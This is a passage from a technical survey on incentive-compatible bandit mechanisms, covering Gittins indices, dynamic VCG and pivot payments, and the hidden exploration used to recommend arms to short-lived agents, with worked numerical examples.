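The Bayesian condition averages over what the other agents may know, and it does not cover an agent that has already lied. Under the periodic condition, reporting honestly from now on is optimal even for an agent that has lied before and now knows everything the others know. This condition still assumes that the others report honestly, and it averages over future events, so an agent may later wish that it had reported differently.

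### The Gittins index

The planner needs a policy that balances learning against immediate reward. Suppose one machine can serve one team a day. A new team's jobs are worth either 1 every day, with a probability of 30 percent, or nothing, and a single trial reveals which. How large a guaranteed daily reward would make the trial pointless? With a guarantee of λ, trying the team once and falling back on the guarantee after a failure is exactly as good as taking the guarantee at once if

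0.3/(1 − δ) + 0.7·δ·λ/(1 − δ) = λ/(1 − δ).

For δ = 0.9, the team's Gittins index λ is about 0.81. The team's expected reward is only 0.3 a day, but a trial is worthwhile against any guarantee below 0.81, because the planner can drop the team after a failure and keep it after a success.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarize the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. They use an example to show that looking one step ahead is not enough. Someone holds an offer of 10 and can pay 1 to open either of two boxes, but can keep only the offer or one prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5; otherwise they are empty. If the person could open only one box, box 1 would be better. But box 2 has the higher index, 13 against 12, and opening it first, then box 1 if box 2 is empty, yields 11.4 on average,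 compared with 11.3 for the reverse order.

A bandit arm's index is the highest ratio of expected discounted reward to expected discounted time that any rule for when to stop using the arm can achieve. (Bergemann and Välimäki print the expectation of the ratio, which is a different quantity.) Gittins proved in the 1970s that always using the arm with the highest index is optimal if the planner uses one arm per round, the arms are independent, and an unused arm does not change. Each index depends only on its own arm, so the planner's work grows linearly with the number of arms.

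### From a fixed charge to a charge for each round

*Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2012; first presented in 2006) combined the index with VCG payments. In each round, its simplest mechanism pays each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards. An agent's own reward plus this payment equals everyone's combined reward, which the planner's policy maximizes when reports are honest. But with n agents, the planner pays out n − 1 times the total reward. To recover the money, Cavallo and colleagues charge each agent an amount that its own reports cannot affect.

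In their bandit version, each arm belongs to an agent who alone sees its rewards. The agents first report their priors. In each round, the planner then does the following:

1. It asks every agent for its current belief and the Gittins index that follows from it.
2. It activates the arm with the highest index.
3. For each agent i, it extends one or more simulated histories of a world without i, using indices that the other agents supply.
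4. It pays agent i the reward that the others really earned in this round, minus their average reward in the simulations without i.

If all agents have the same discount factor, honest reporting is an equilibrium from every date onward. Some reports don't affect the planner's choices, so agents have no positive reason to make them honestly. Cavallo and colleagues suggest using random consistency checks, with fines, to give agents a reason.

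But agents may later want to leave. In an example for the general version of the mechanism, one agent earns 0.4 per round, and the other is equally likely to earn 0 or 1 per round. The planner pays the first agent whatever the second earns and charges it 0.5, the expected value of that payment. If the second agent turns out to earn nothing, the first has only its own 0.4 to set against the charge, so it loses 0.1 in every round from then on.

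Bergemann and Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism avoids this by recalculating the charge in every round from current reports. Let a be the best allocation for everyone and b the best allocation if agent i were absent. Let W₋ᵢ be the most that the others can expect to earn in total, without i, from a given point on. Agent i pays

p_i = (others' reward now from b − others' reward now from a) + δ·(W₋ᵢ after b − W₋ᵢ after a).

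The payment covers the loss that agent i's presence causes the others in this round, including any change to their prospects.

Suppose agent i will be honest from tomorrow on and will then earn exactly what it adds to the total. Whatever it reports today, its utility is the total value everyone can expect after today's allocation, minus today's W₋ᵢ. Its report cannot change W₋ᵢ, and an honest report leads the planner to maximize the first term. A single lie therefore never helps, and a standard result in dynamic programming extends this to any series of lies. This holds whatever the others currently know, so the mechanism is periodic ex post incentive compatible. From any date on, an honest agent expects to gain what it adds to the total, which is never negative, and the planner never has to pay anyone.

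When the agents compete for a single item, the winner pays (1 − δ)·W₋ᵢ and the losers pay nothing. With two agents, this payment equals the loser's current expected reward, but with more agents it can be higher. Suppose the losers are a team that always earns 0.6 a day and the new team with the 30 percent chance. Without the winner, the planner would try the new team first, and the two losers together could expect 6.78, which is W₋ᵢ. The winner pays a tenth of that, 0.678 a day, although neither loser expects to earn more than 0.6 a day.

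Other payment schedules, such as ones that postpone charges, give the same incentives. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that theirs is the only efficient mechanism with these guarantees in which agents neither pay nor receive anything once they can no longer affect the allocation, provided that agents' preferences can vary widely enough.

### Two teams and one machine for two days

Suppose two teams share a machine for two days, and earnings on both days count equally. Team 1 earns 0.6 on any day it has the machine. Team 2 earns either 1 every day it has the machine or nothing on any day, with equal probability. Team 2 finds out which by using the machine once, and nobody else sees the result.

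Giving team 1 both days is worth 1.2. If team 2 goes first, the planner can expect 0.5 on the first day. On the second day, the planner can expect 1 if team 2 succeeded and 0.6 if it failed, an average of 0.8. The total is 1.3, so the planner tries team 2 first. The table shows each team's reward minus its payment.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 after success | Day 2 after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine goes to | Team 2 | Team 2 | Team 1 |
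| Team 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 − 0 |
| Team 2 | 0.5 − 0.6 on average | 1 − 0.6 | 0 |

Team 2 pays 0.6 whenever it has the machine, because that is what team 1 loses. It expects to lose 0.1 on the first day, when it tries the machine, and to gain 0.2 on the second. Its overall expected gain of 0.1 equals what its presence adds to the total.

Lying does not help either team. If team 2 hides a success, it gives up 0.4, and if it hides a failure, it pays 0.6 and earns nothing. If team 2 had started with only a 40 percent chance of success, the planner would not have given it the first day, and exaggerating that chance would have cost it 0.04 on average. Team 1 could get the first day by claiming to earn 0.8, but it would then pay 0.5 a day for the machine and keep 0.2 over the two days. If it is honest, it has an even chance of using the machine on the second day without paying, which is worth 0.3 on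 average.

In this mechanism, the agents' reports determine who explores. A truthful deterministic pay-per-click mechanism cannot allow this because its prices must be right for every pattern of clicks, whereas here the price only has to be right on average. Even if team 1's reward were uncertain, with a mean of 0.6, team 2 would pay 0.6 for the first day, and the planner could set that price without trying team 1. This is possible because truthful reporting only has to be best on average over future outcomes. After a failure, team 2 has lost 0.6 and would have done better by claiming a lower chance of success.

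### Balancing the budget or maximizing revenue

In the two-day example, the teams produce 1.3 on average and pay the planner 0.9 of it. *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism* (Athey and Segal, 2013) constructs an efficient, Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism in which all payments stay among the agents. The mechanism pays each agent for the change its report makes to the others' expected payoffs.

Before team 2 reports the result of its trial, team 1 can expect 0.3 from the second day. A reported failure raises this to 0.6, so team 1 pays team 2 the 0.3 gain. A reported success lowers it to zero, so team 2 pays team 1 the 0.3 loss. After a failure, team 2 gets 0.3 if it is honest and loses 0.3 if it lies. After a success, it ends up with 0.7 if honest and 0.3 if it lies. As long as team 2 is honest, the payment averages zero, so team 1 cannot use its own earlier reports to make the payment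 more favourable. This argument depends on everyone's honesty and on a correct prior, which is why the guarantee is only Bayesian. Bergemann and Välimäki add that, to keep agents from leaving, Athey and Segal need patient agents and conditions on how information evolves in the long run.

Kakade and colleagues instead maximize the seller's profit. In their main application, an advertiser knows from the start what it earns on a sale but learns only gradually how often a display leads to one. Before the first display, each advertiser pays a fee and receives a weight, both based on its reported profit per sale. The planner then runs the dynamic pivot mechanism on weighted values. If profits per sale are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an advertiser with profit s gets the weight 2 − 1/s, so the planner treats each sale as worth 2s − 1.

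The weights make the allocation inefficient. An advertiser that earns 0.8 per sale and sells on 10 percent of displays has a value of 0.08 per display, and one that earns 0.6 and sells on 20 percent has a value of 0.12. Their weighted values are 0.06 and 0.04, so once the sales rates are known, the seller shows the less valuable advertisement. This inefficiency never fades, because profit per sale affects every round. With a single buyer, the mechanism reduces to a menu in which the buyer can pay a larger initial fee to get a lower constant price.

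The seller earns as much as if it could observe the sales rates itself, so advertisers profit only from what they knew at the start. This result requires that an agent's initial knowledge not help predict what the agent learns later, and that this knowledge affect the agent's values only by scaling or shifting them. Kakade and colleagues give examples where these conditions fail and private learning reduces the seller's revenue. To keep the later rounds periodic ex post truthful, they also let agents report their whole history again each round, so that an agent can correct an earlier lie.

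### How much depends on the assumptions

The prior has to be right. Suppose the planner infers team 2's chance of success from the test results that team 2 reports. If an honest report leads the planner to infer 40 percent when the correct figure is 50, team 1 gets the machine on both days, and team 2 can gain 0.1 by inventing better results. The assumption that agents' information is independent also matters. If both teams' rewards depend on the quality of the machine, a failure reported by team 2 also lowers the planner's estimate for team 1, which reduces the price team 2 pays. Cavallo and colleagues acknowledge that when initial knowledge is poor, their simulated charge may be little better than a random guess.

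Even a correct prior does not guarantee low regret in every case. Suppose a new team has a 5 percent chance of earning 1 every round and otherwise earns nothing. Its Gittins index is about 0.34 when δ is 0.9. If the alternative always earns 0.6, the planner never tries the new team, and if that team is the better one, the planner loses 0.4 in every round. Worst-case regret is therefore proportional to T. This does not contradict the T^(2/3) lower bounds of the earlier sections, because the Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected discounted reward under the prior, while those bounds concern worst-case regret.

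Computing the optimal policy is often infeasible because the number of joint situations generally grows exponentially with the number of agents. The index gives an optimal policy only in special cases, which do not include the cluster from the opening section, where the planner assigns two machines at once. Scully and Terenin describe applications in which index rules perform very well without being optimal, but a nearly optimal policy does not guarantee exact truthfulness. A planner who chose the highest expected reward would give team 1 both days, and team 2 could gain 0.1 by claiming a 70 percent chance of success.

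Finally, agents must be able to pay and must care only about their average payoff. In the two-day example, team 2 loses 0.6 half the time, which a team without a budget could not afford. Later sections cover planners who use priors without money, either to recommend options to agents who arrive only once or to ensure that agents who stay have little to gain from lying.

Planners without a prior can still learn the dynamic VCG mechanism, but they give up exact truthfulness. This is true of both the method of Lyu and colleagues from the previous section and *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022), which relies on data from past interactions.

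### Agents who register the same arm twice

Agents may have a prior that the planner lacks. In *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents*, Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi (2025) consider a platform that repeatedly chooses among items from different creators and pays the chosen item's creator a fixed share of the reward. The platform sees the rewards itself. Creators know only the distribution of their items' quality, and they can register the same item more than once. An algorithm is replication-proof if, for any number of rounds, each creator's dominant strategy is to register every original item exactly once.

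In earlier work, Shin and others assumed that creators know the quality of their items. Under UCB rules, such creators want to register endless copies, which makes regret proportional to T. The new paper shows that UCB fails even with a single creator if that creator is uncertain about quality.

A seven-round example shows how this can happen. A creator has two items, each of which always yields 1 or always yields 0, with equal probability. Copying an item matters only if one is good and the other bad. Under UCB1 with the confidence radius from the opening section, the platform tries each item once, uses the good one for four more rounds and returns to the bad one in round 7, for a total reward of 5. If the creator has copied the good item, the platform does not return to the bad one within the seven rounds, and the total is 6. If the creator has copied the bad item, the platform tries the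 bad item and its copy once each and uses the good one in the other five rounds, so the total is still 5. Copying an item therefore raises the average total from 5 to 5.5, even though the creator does not know which item is better.

Explore-then-commit removes this advantage. With m trials per item, the platform loses m in the original case. With a copy, it loses either m or 2m, depending on which item the creator copied, for an average of 1.5m. Shin and colleagues prove that explore-then-commit is replication-proof for one creator. For several creators, they use it first to choose a creator and then to choose among that creator's items, so copies do not bring a creator more attention. The platform also discards its early statistics on individual items once it has chosen a creator. Regret grows more slowly than T. Shin and colleagues leave open whether a replication-proof algorithm can work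 without a fixed exploration schedule.

### Learning what agents believe

The adaptive mechanism in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* starts without a prior and estimates one from the agents' reports. The paper's main example is image labelling. In each round, agents can spend effort to inspect a picture. The planner doesn't know the right label, so it pays agents by comparing each one's report with another agent's, a method called peer prediction.

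Suppose that half the pictures show cats and half show tigers, that two agents each identify 90 percent correctly, and that inspecting a picture costs an agent 0.1. If both inspect it, they agree 82 percent of the time. The planner could pay each agent 1 if the reports match and charge it 1 if they differ. When the other agent is honest, an agent earns 0.54 on average, after costs, by inspecting and reporting truthfully. It earns nothing by guessing and loses 0.74 by inspecting and reporting the opposite.

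A planner who knows these probabilities can reduce the stakes from 1 to 5/32. An honest agent then earns 0.1 on average, just enough to cover its effort. But if the agents' true accuracy is only 80 percent, the expected payment falls to about 0.056, too little to make inspecting the pictures worthwhile. Stakes of 1 protect against such an error in the prior, because they keep honest work worthwhile at any accuracy above about 66 percent.

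The adaptive mechanism reduces its safety margin as it learns. In a short initial phase, the planner obtains the true labels from an outside source and pays agents for matching them. It then estimates how the agents' reports are related and sets payments with a margin that covers the estimation error. It updates the estimate and the payments in stages, each twice as long as the one before. The excess payment in round t is roughly proportional to the estimation error, which shrinks like 1/√t, so the total over T rounds grows like √T. The planner avoids the T^(2/3) rate because every round produces honest reports it can learn from, so it needs no separate trials after the initial phase.

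This result depends on agents caring only about the current round. A patient agent could report carelessly for a while to make its work look less reliable, then collect the higher payments the planner would need to keep it honest.

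## Recommending exploration to short-lived agents

Agents who appear only once, like the restaurant visitors in the opening section, have little reason to explore. A planner that cannot pay agents or give them orders can still get them to explore if it alone sees the results of earlier choices, because its recommendations then contain information that agents want.

Kremer, Mansour and Perry introduced this model in 2014, mainly for two arms with fixed rewards. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, extended it to random rewards and more arms. In each round, a new agent arrives, hears a recommendation, chooses an arm and leaves. The planner sees the reward, but other agents do not. Everyone knows the planner's algorithm and shares a prior over the mean rewards μ_i. The algorithm is BIC if, for every round and all arms i and j,

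E[μ_i | the planner recommends i] ≥ E[μ_j | the planner recommends i],

assuming that all earlier agents followed their recommendations. BIC here concerns following advice, whereas for the long-lived agents of the previous section it concerned honest reports. The planner loses nothing by sending only the name of an arm, since any longer message would also lead the agent to choose some arm, which the planner could have named instead.

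### Hiding the explorer

Suppose each of two arms gives the same reward every time it is chosen. Arm 1's reward is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and arm 2's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first agent chooses arm 1, since its expected reward is 0.5 and arm 2's is 0.4, and the planner sees the reward. If the planner published a reward of 0.9, no later agent would try arm 2. If arm 2's reward were in fact 1, each of them would get 0.1 less than they could have.

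The planner instead keeps the result secret and treats the next L agents as a group. It picks one at random as the explorer and sends that agent to arm 2. It sends the others to the arm that now looks better, which is arm 1 if the result was 0.9 and arm 2 if it was 0.1. The agents do not know which of them is the explorer.

Should an agent who hears "arm 2" go there? An agent has a 1/L chance of being the explorer, and for the explorer arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by 0.1 on average. Otherwise the agent hears "arm 2" only if arm 1 pays 0.1. This happens half the time, and arm 2 is then better by 0.3 on average, which contributes 0.15. Weighting the two cases by 1 and L − 1, following the advice pays if

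−0.1 + 0.15(L − 1) ≥ 0.

The group size L must be at least 1.67, so groups of two are enough. An agent who hears "arm 2" then concludes that there is a two-thirds probability that arm 1 yields 0.1. It expects about 0.37 from arm 1 and 0.40 from arm 2. An agent who hears "arm 1" knows that arm 1 yields 0.9.

The algorithm of Mansour and colleagues uses this idea to collect k samples of each of two arms:

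1. The planner recommends arm 1, which has the higher prior mean, to the first k or L agents, whichever number is larger.
2. It uses their rewards to work out which arm now has the higher expected reward. This is the exploit arm.
3. It divides the next kL agents into k groups of L. In each group it sends one random agent to arm 2 and the rest to the exploit arm.

Let Y be the expected value of μ₂ − μ₁ given the samples of arm 1. The algorithm is BIC if L is at least

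1 + (prior mean of arm 1 − prior mean of arm 2) / (E[Y | Y > 0]·Pr(Y > 0)),

and at least the number of samples used to calculate Y. In the example, the numerator is 0.1 and the denominator is 0.3 × 0.5. With L = 2, the planner can collect 100 samples of each arm in 300 rounds.

Exploration lowers agents' expected reward, but never below what they would expect without the planner. In groups of two, each agent expects a reward of 0.525 before hearing the advice, compared with 0.5 from choosing arm 1 without any advice and 0.65 if the planner never explored. Mansour and colleagues see this guarantee as a form of fairness. They suggest medical trials as an application, though they call it highly idealized. A trial's organizers can recommend a treatment without revealing interim results that could bias patients and doctors.

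### When no advice is persuasive enough

The group size depends heavily on the prior. If arm 2's mean were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the planner would need groups of 7, and with a mean of 0.11 it would need groups of 79. If the mean were 0.1 or less, no group size would work, because arm 2 would never look better than arm 1, whatever reward arm 1 gave.

Mansour and colleagues therefore assume that some possible set of results from arm 1 would make arm 2 look better than arm 1. They prove that this condition is necessary if agents must strictly prefer to follow the advice. Until someone tries arm 2, the planner has only results from arm 1. If none of these could make arm 2 look better, a recommendation of arm 2 cannot do so either, and the same reasoning applies in every later round. The condition can fail even when agents' priors are not extreme. If agents expect arm 2 to be slightly worse, and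 arm 1's rewards reveal nothing about the difference between the arms, no number of samples of arm 1 will persuade anyone to try arm 2.

With more than two arms, an agent who hears "arm 5" must not want to switch to any of the other arms. The planner therefore explores the arms in order of prior mean and updates the exploit arm before it moves on to the next one. The condition on the prior becomes stronger too. After enough samples of the earlier arms, each arm must have a probability of at least ρ of looking better than all the others by at least τ. Groups are then large enough if

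L ≥ 2 + (expected reward of the best arm − lowest prior mean)/(τρ).

If the numerator is 0.3 and both τ and ρ are 0.1, L must be at least 32. If ρ falls to 0.001, L must be at least 3,002. The chance that one arm looks better than all the others can shrink exponentially as the number of arms grows, so the required group size can also grow exponentially.

### Any bandit algorithm, slowed down

Once the planner has initial samples of every arm, it can run any bandit algorithm in the same way. In each group of L agents, one random agent gets the arm that the bandit algorithm chooses next. The others get the arm with the highest expected reward given all the data so far. The planner gives the bandit algorithm only the rewards from the randomly chosen agents.

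The proof that this method is BIC assumes the worst case, in which the bandit algorithm chooses an arm whenever that arm looks inferior. The groups are large enough to keep the method BIC even then, so the planner does not need to know how the algorithm works. Mansour and colleagues therefore call the method a black-box reduction.

The other agents' arm is, on average, at least as good as the one the bandit algorithm chooses. If R(t) is the algorithm's regret over t rounds, averaged over the prior, then the regret of the whole scheme is at most

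L·R(t/L) + c·(expected gap between the best and worst arms),

where c is the number of rounds spent on the initial samples. (The theorem gives c as k + Lk, but this is correct only for two arms. With m arms, the sampling procedure takes k + (m − 1)Lk rounds.) For an algorithm with regret of order √t, the first term is √L times the original regret. A group size of 100 thus multiplies regret by 10, but the growth rate stays the same.

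The reduction also works when the planner sees each agent's context, such as a patient's age, or when its goals differ from the agents'. For example, a regulator that wants to ban the worst products could use an algorithm that looks for them, even though no customer wants to try them.

The black-box reduction requires the planner to know the prior exactly. Mansour and colleagues also give an algorithm that needs only the order of the arms' prior means, the lowest of these means to within a factor of two, and a sample size N large enough for the prior. It compares average rewards and gradually eliminates arms. Its regret for m arms over T rounds is at most N + N²(m − 1) plus a term of order √(mT log(TN)), whatever the true means are. With five arms and N = 50, the first two terms total about 10,000. If the gap between the best arm's mean and the others is constant, regret grows only logarithmically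 in T.

Unlike the pay-per-click mechanisms, these algorithms have no prices to compute, so the planner can let early results decide what to explore next.

### Thompson sampling after a warm start

Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, needs no explorers hidden in groups once it has enough data. In each round, it draws a set of possible mean rewards from the planner's current beliefs and chooses the arm that is best in that draw. It therefore chooses each arm with the current probability that the arm is best.

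Before any trials, Thompson sampling is not BIC in the two-arm example. It recommends arm 2 with probability 0.4, the chance that arm 2 pays 1, but this recommendation contains no information, and the agent still prefers arm 1. After one trial of each arm, the planner knows both payoffs and recommends arm 2 only if it pays 1. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, prove that for independent arms there is always a sufficient number of initial samples. Up to a constant factor, the planner needs

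(1/ε²)·log(1/δ)

samples of each arm. Here ε is the smallest value, over all pairs of arms i and j, of the average of μ_i − μ_j with negative values counted as zero. The other parameter, δ, is the smallest prior probability that any given arm is the best. If all arms have the same prior mean, Thompson sampling is BIC without any initial data.

The proof tracks the expected advantage of arm i over arm j given the data, multiplied by the current probability that arm i is the best. On average, this product never decreases as data accumulate. If the prior means are equal, the product starts at zero, so advice to choose arm i is acceptable from the first round. If they are unequal, it may start below zero. But it would be positive if the planner knew the arms' true means, and the initial samples bring the planner close enough to knowing them for the advice to be acceptable.

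The number of initial samples grows at most linearly with the number of arms K if the priors all come from a fixed finite set in which no arm rules out another. For Beta priors with bounded parameters, a common way to describe beliefs about success rates, it grows only as log K. A platform could buy these samples, perhaps by charging each restaurant an entry fee to cover its trials.

Getting agents to supply the samples through recommendations is harder. Sellke and Slivkins designed an algorithm that explores at an increasing rate. Once there is a small chance that the planner has already explored an arm, a recommendation of that arm may reflect good results, so agents are more willing to follow it and the planner can explore more often. The chance that the arm has been explored is multiplied by 1 + λ in each phase, where λ depends on the prior. If that chance starts at 1 in 1,000 and λ is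 0.1, exploration is certain after 73 phases.

For Beta and truncated normal priors, the time this takes is polynomial in the number of arms but exponential in a power of 1/σ, where σ is the smallest standard deviation among the priors, so agents with firm opinions are very hard to persuade. Sellke and Slivkins also prove a lower bound on the time needed to try every arm even once. If every prior has at least a constant variance, their algorithm's time is at most a fixed power of this bound. The switch to Thompson sampling must happen at a fixed time, because it could reveal the results if its timing depended on them. Total regret is then at most the usual √(KT) plus the number of initial rounds.

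These results require independent arms, but a platform with thousands of products would want to use each trial to learn about similar products. In a linear model, each option is a list of d numbers, and its average reward is a sum of these numbers with unknown weights. Sellke showed earlier that Thompson sampling can be approximately BIC in this model after initial exploration, but that collecting the initial data can take a number of rounds exponential in d. In the hard cases, the options form a solid with corners, and the option that looks best at first is one of the corners. A small amount of evidence then doesn't change which option looks best, so the planner cannot use it to persuade agents to try a different one.

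*Geometry Meets Incentives* (Schiffer and Sellke, 2025) shows that this obstacle disappears if the options form a ball. The best option is then the point on the surface in the direction of the expected weights, and almost any new evidence moves it slightly. The planner first finds an acceptable recommendation with a very small component in an unexplored direction. Repeating it provides enough information to find another whose component in that direction is at least twice as large. Twenty doublings increase a component of one millionth to about 1. The number of rounds depends only on the logarithm of the initial component, so it is polynomial in d even if that component is exponentially small.

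The prior must leave some chance that the weights point in any given direction, and it must not be too concentrated or too spread out. Schiffer and Sellke expect the result to extend to other smooth shapes, but a finite catalogue of products is not smooth. Thompson sampling after this stage is in general only approximately BIC, so an agent might still gain a little by ignoring the advice.

### Types and menus

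So far, all agents have had the same preferences. If some visitors are vegans and others want steak, the best recommendation depends on the visitor. *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2019) compares three cases, which differ in what the planner learns about each agent's preferences, or type. With public types, the planner sees the agent's type on arrival. With reported types, it learns the type only after making its recommendation, for example from a survey. With private types, it never learns the type.

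Their example has two types of agent, two restaurants and two possible states of the world, all equally likely. The reward depends on all three:

| | State 1, restaurant A | State 1, restaurant B | State 2, restaurant A | State 2, restaurant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Type 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Without further information, both types expect 2.5 from A and 2 from B, so the first agent chooses A. If the planner knows that agent's type, the reward reveals the state, since an agent of type 1, for example, can get 3 from A only in state 1. The planner can then send one type to B, which raises the average reward to 3. If types are private, a reward of 3 is equally likely in both states. Later visits to A are no more informative, so nobody ever tries B and the average remains 2.5.

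When the planner does not know the agent's type, it recommends a menu that assigns an arm to every type, because the right arm differs between types. In state 1, the menu would be "B for type 1, A for type 2". BIC then requires every type to prefer its own entry, given what the whole menu reveals.

A type-action pair is explorable if some BIC policy eventually leads agents of that type to take that action. Immorlica and colleagues prove that exactly the same pairs are explorable when agents report their types as when types are public, although exploration can take much longer with reported types. With private types, the set of explorable pairs is the same or smaller. A wider variety of types helps exploration when types are public, because results from one type can make another type willing to try a new action. When types are private, more variety can hinder exploration, because the planner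 cannot tell which type of agent received the reward it observed.

When agents report their rewards, they cannot gain by lying because the recommendation comes before the report. They do not gain by telling the truth either, so the model assumes that indifferent agents answer the survey honestly.

### Reporting a context before the assignment

Agents have a stronger motive to lie when they report before the assignment and their report influences it. In an adaptive clinical trial, the hospital assigns treatments partly based on the medical history that volunteers report. *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts* (Hu and Duan, 2025) gives the example of patients who misreport past allergies or anaemia to avoid a less established drug.

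In this model, each agent has a context x, one of a finite list of vectors, and reports it to the planner, who then chooses an arm for the agent. Arm k gives a reward of x·θ_k plus noise, where θ_k is unknown. Each agent sees all past contexts, choices and rewards, along with the probability of getting each arm for every possible report. Agents can lie about their contexts but cannot refuse the arm they get.

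Thompson sampling is not truthful here. Suppose two contexts are equally common and agents in both expect arm 1 to be better. The planner knows more about context A, so it gives arm 1 with probability 0.9 to agents who report A and with probability 0.6 to those who report B. Agents with context B then do better by reporting A. Hu and Duan prove that such lies can make Thompson sampling's regret proportional to T, because the planner may never discover the best arm for one of the contexts. UCB rules have the same weakness.

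Their mechanism adjusts the Thompson sampling probabilities in each round just enough to remove the motive to lie. Let p(x) be the list of arm probabilities under Thompson sampling for context x, and let q(x) be the new list. A linear program, which optimizes a linear objective under linear constraints, chooses q to make the largest change in any single probability as small as possible. The constraints are:

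- Under the current estimates, an agent with context x expects at least as much from q(x) as from q(x′), for every other context x′.
- Each arm's overall probability, averaged over how often the contexts occur, is the same under q as under p.
- Each q(x) is a valid list of probabilities.

In the example, both contexts must get arm 1 with the same probability, and the average must stay at 0.75, so each gets 0.75. A solution always exists, because the planner can give every context the same average probabilities. When contexts favour different arms, the program can usually keep more of the original differences. Hu and Duan also suggest a faster method that averages only within groups of contexts that envy one another. This works for two contexts, but with three or more, averaging can leave one context worse off and make it envy a context outside its group.

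For two contexts with normally distributed priors and noise, Hu and Duan prove that regret grows like ln T. If both contexts have the same best arm, the result follows from the second constraint, because the planner uses each inferior arm as often on average as Thompson sampling would. If the best arms differ, agents' motive to lie fades as the estimates improve, and the proof bounds the number of rounds this takes.

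Explore-then-commit and ε-greedy are also truthful in this model. Hu and Duan contrast their T^(2/3) regret with the new ln T bound, but the T^(2/3) rate is a worst case over all gaps, while the ln T bound holds for fixed gaps. The new bound also has large constants. When the best arms differ, it contains a term of 2,048/Δ² times a logarithm, where Δ is the smallest gap for a context. For a gap of 0.1, the multiplier is over 200,000, so the bound is of little use for a trial with a few hundred patients.

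The simulations are more encouraging. With six arms, several contexts and 2,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs, the mechanism's regret grew more slowly than T. It was higher than Thompson sampling's with truthful agents, and the gap widened with more contexts. In a smaller test with two contexts and 50 rounds, the mechanism's regret grew much like Thompson sampling's, even with Laplace noise. Hu and Duan describe Laplace and Cauchy noise as sub-Gaussian, but both have tails too heavy for that, so these tests fall outside the usual theory.

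### Agents without a common prior

Real visitors may not reason like this. To follow hidden exploration for the intended reason, they would need to know the prior and the algorithm, calculate what a recommendation implies, and trust the planner to keep to its announced policy. Mansour and colleagues allow for different priors in their specific algorithm, but all agents must agree on the order of the arms, and the planner must know that order.

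*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, February 2026) removed this requirement. The planner knows nothing about the agents' beliefs, which may contradict one another, and the true rewards may change over time. Instead, agents must be unsure of their place in the queue.

The argument uses swap regret, which measures how much better a planner could have done by consistently replacing one recommended arm with another, such as every "arm 2" with "arm 1". Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in any of T positions. If it hears "arm 2" and considers switching to arm 1, its expected gain depends on the average gain from that swap over all the rounds in which the planner recommends arm 2. An algorithm with low swap regret keeps this average small for any rewards, and therefore for any beliefs the agent has about them.

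An agent may know roughly where it falls in the sequence of rounds, so Ramalingam and colleagues use an existing bandit algorithm with low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. If an agent thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere in a stretch of L rounds, its possible gain from ignoring the advice tends to zero as long as L grows sufficiently faster than √T. Following the advice is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning no agent can gain much by deviating if the others comply. Each agent must also believe that rewards change slowly and that every arm has probability at least α of being the best by at least Δ.

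According to the paper's introduction, it is enough, roughly speaking, for customers to be unsure of their position by about 500 places either way. The theorem requires much more uncertainty at realistic scales. With a million agents, two arms with stable rewards, α = 0.25, Δ = 0.2, and the unspecified constant in the regret bound set to 1, an agent with no idea of its position can gain at most about 0.04 by ignoring the advice. If the agent can narrow its position to a range of 100,000 places, the limit rises to 0.38, which is a weak guarantee when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The theorem gives no guarantee if the range is below about 30,000 places.

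Agents may also know things that the planner doesn't. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro's *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (July 2026) considers such agents, including diners who hear about a restaurant from friends and drivers who hear traffic reports on the radio. In one example, arm 1 has a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each pull of arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each agent has a 50% chance of secretly seeing the full history.

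The first agent chooses arm 1. If arm 1 yields more than 0.4, an informed agent will not be the first to try arm 2. The planner can't tell who is informed, so it cannot recommend arm 2 in a way that every agent would accept. Under a Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) policy, nobody ever tries arm 2, which loses at least 0.072 in reward per round on average. If the planner knew which agents were informed, it could recommend the arm they already preferred and hide its exploration among the rest.

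Chakarov and colleagues propose dropping the requirement that every agent follow a recommendation. The planner may send any message, and agents may take any action that is not dominated. An action is dominated if another is never worse and sometimes better, across all the priors the agent considers possible and all the reasonable ways earlier agents might have behaved. The planner must achieve low regret whichever undominated actions agents choose. This model doesn't require a single prior or an assumption about how agents break ties. In the example with secretly informed agents, regret grows more slowly than T under a suitable policy.

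However, this result covers particular cases in which rewards never vary. Chakarov and colleagues also construct a case with outside information in which every policy has regret proportional to T. In another case, agents have no single prior and no outside information. Recommendations work there if agents follow all acceptable advice, but no policy works if agents may choose any undominated action. Small mistakes can also matter, since in one case regret becomes proportional to T once agents also accept actions that are only approximately undominated.

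The two 2026 papers therefore address the objection about a common prior more fully than the objection about reasoning. In Ramalingam and colleagues' model, agents can skip the calculations if they trust the regret guarantee and expect others to comply, but in Chakarov and colleagues' model, they must still work out what a message implies under the planner's policy. In Immorlica and colleagues' 2020 approach, the planner instead shows each agent a selected part of the record, and agents judge the arms by the results they see.

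## Allocating without payments by testing reports

The agents in the previous section left after one round. When agents stay, a planner that cannot charge them can still make lying unprofitable, because it controls what they receive later. To do this, it needs evidence that an agent has lied, and the mechanisms in this section differ mainly in where they get that evidence.

### Fixed shares and unknown values

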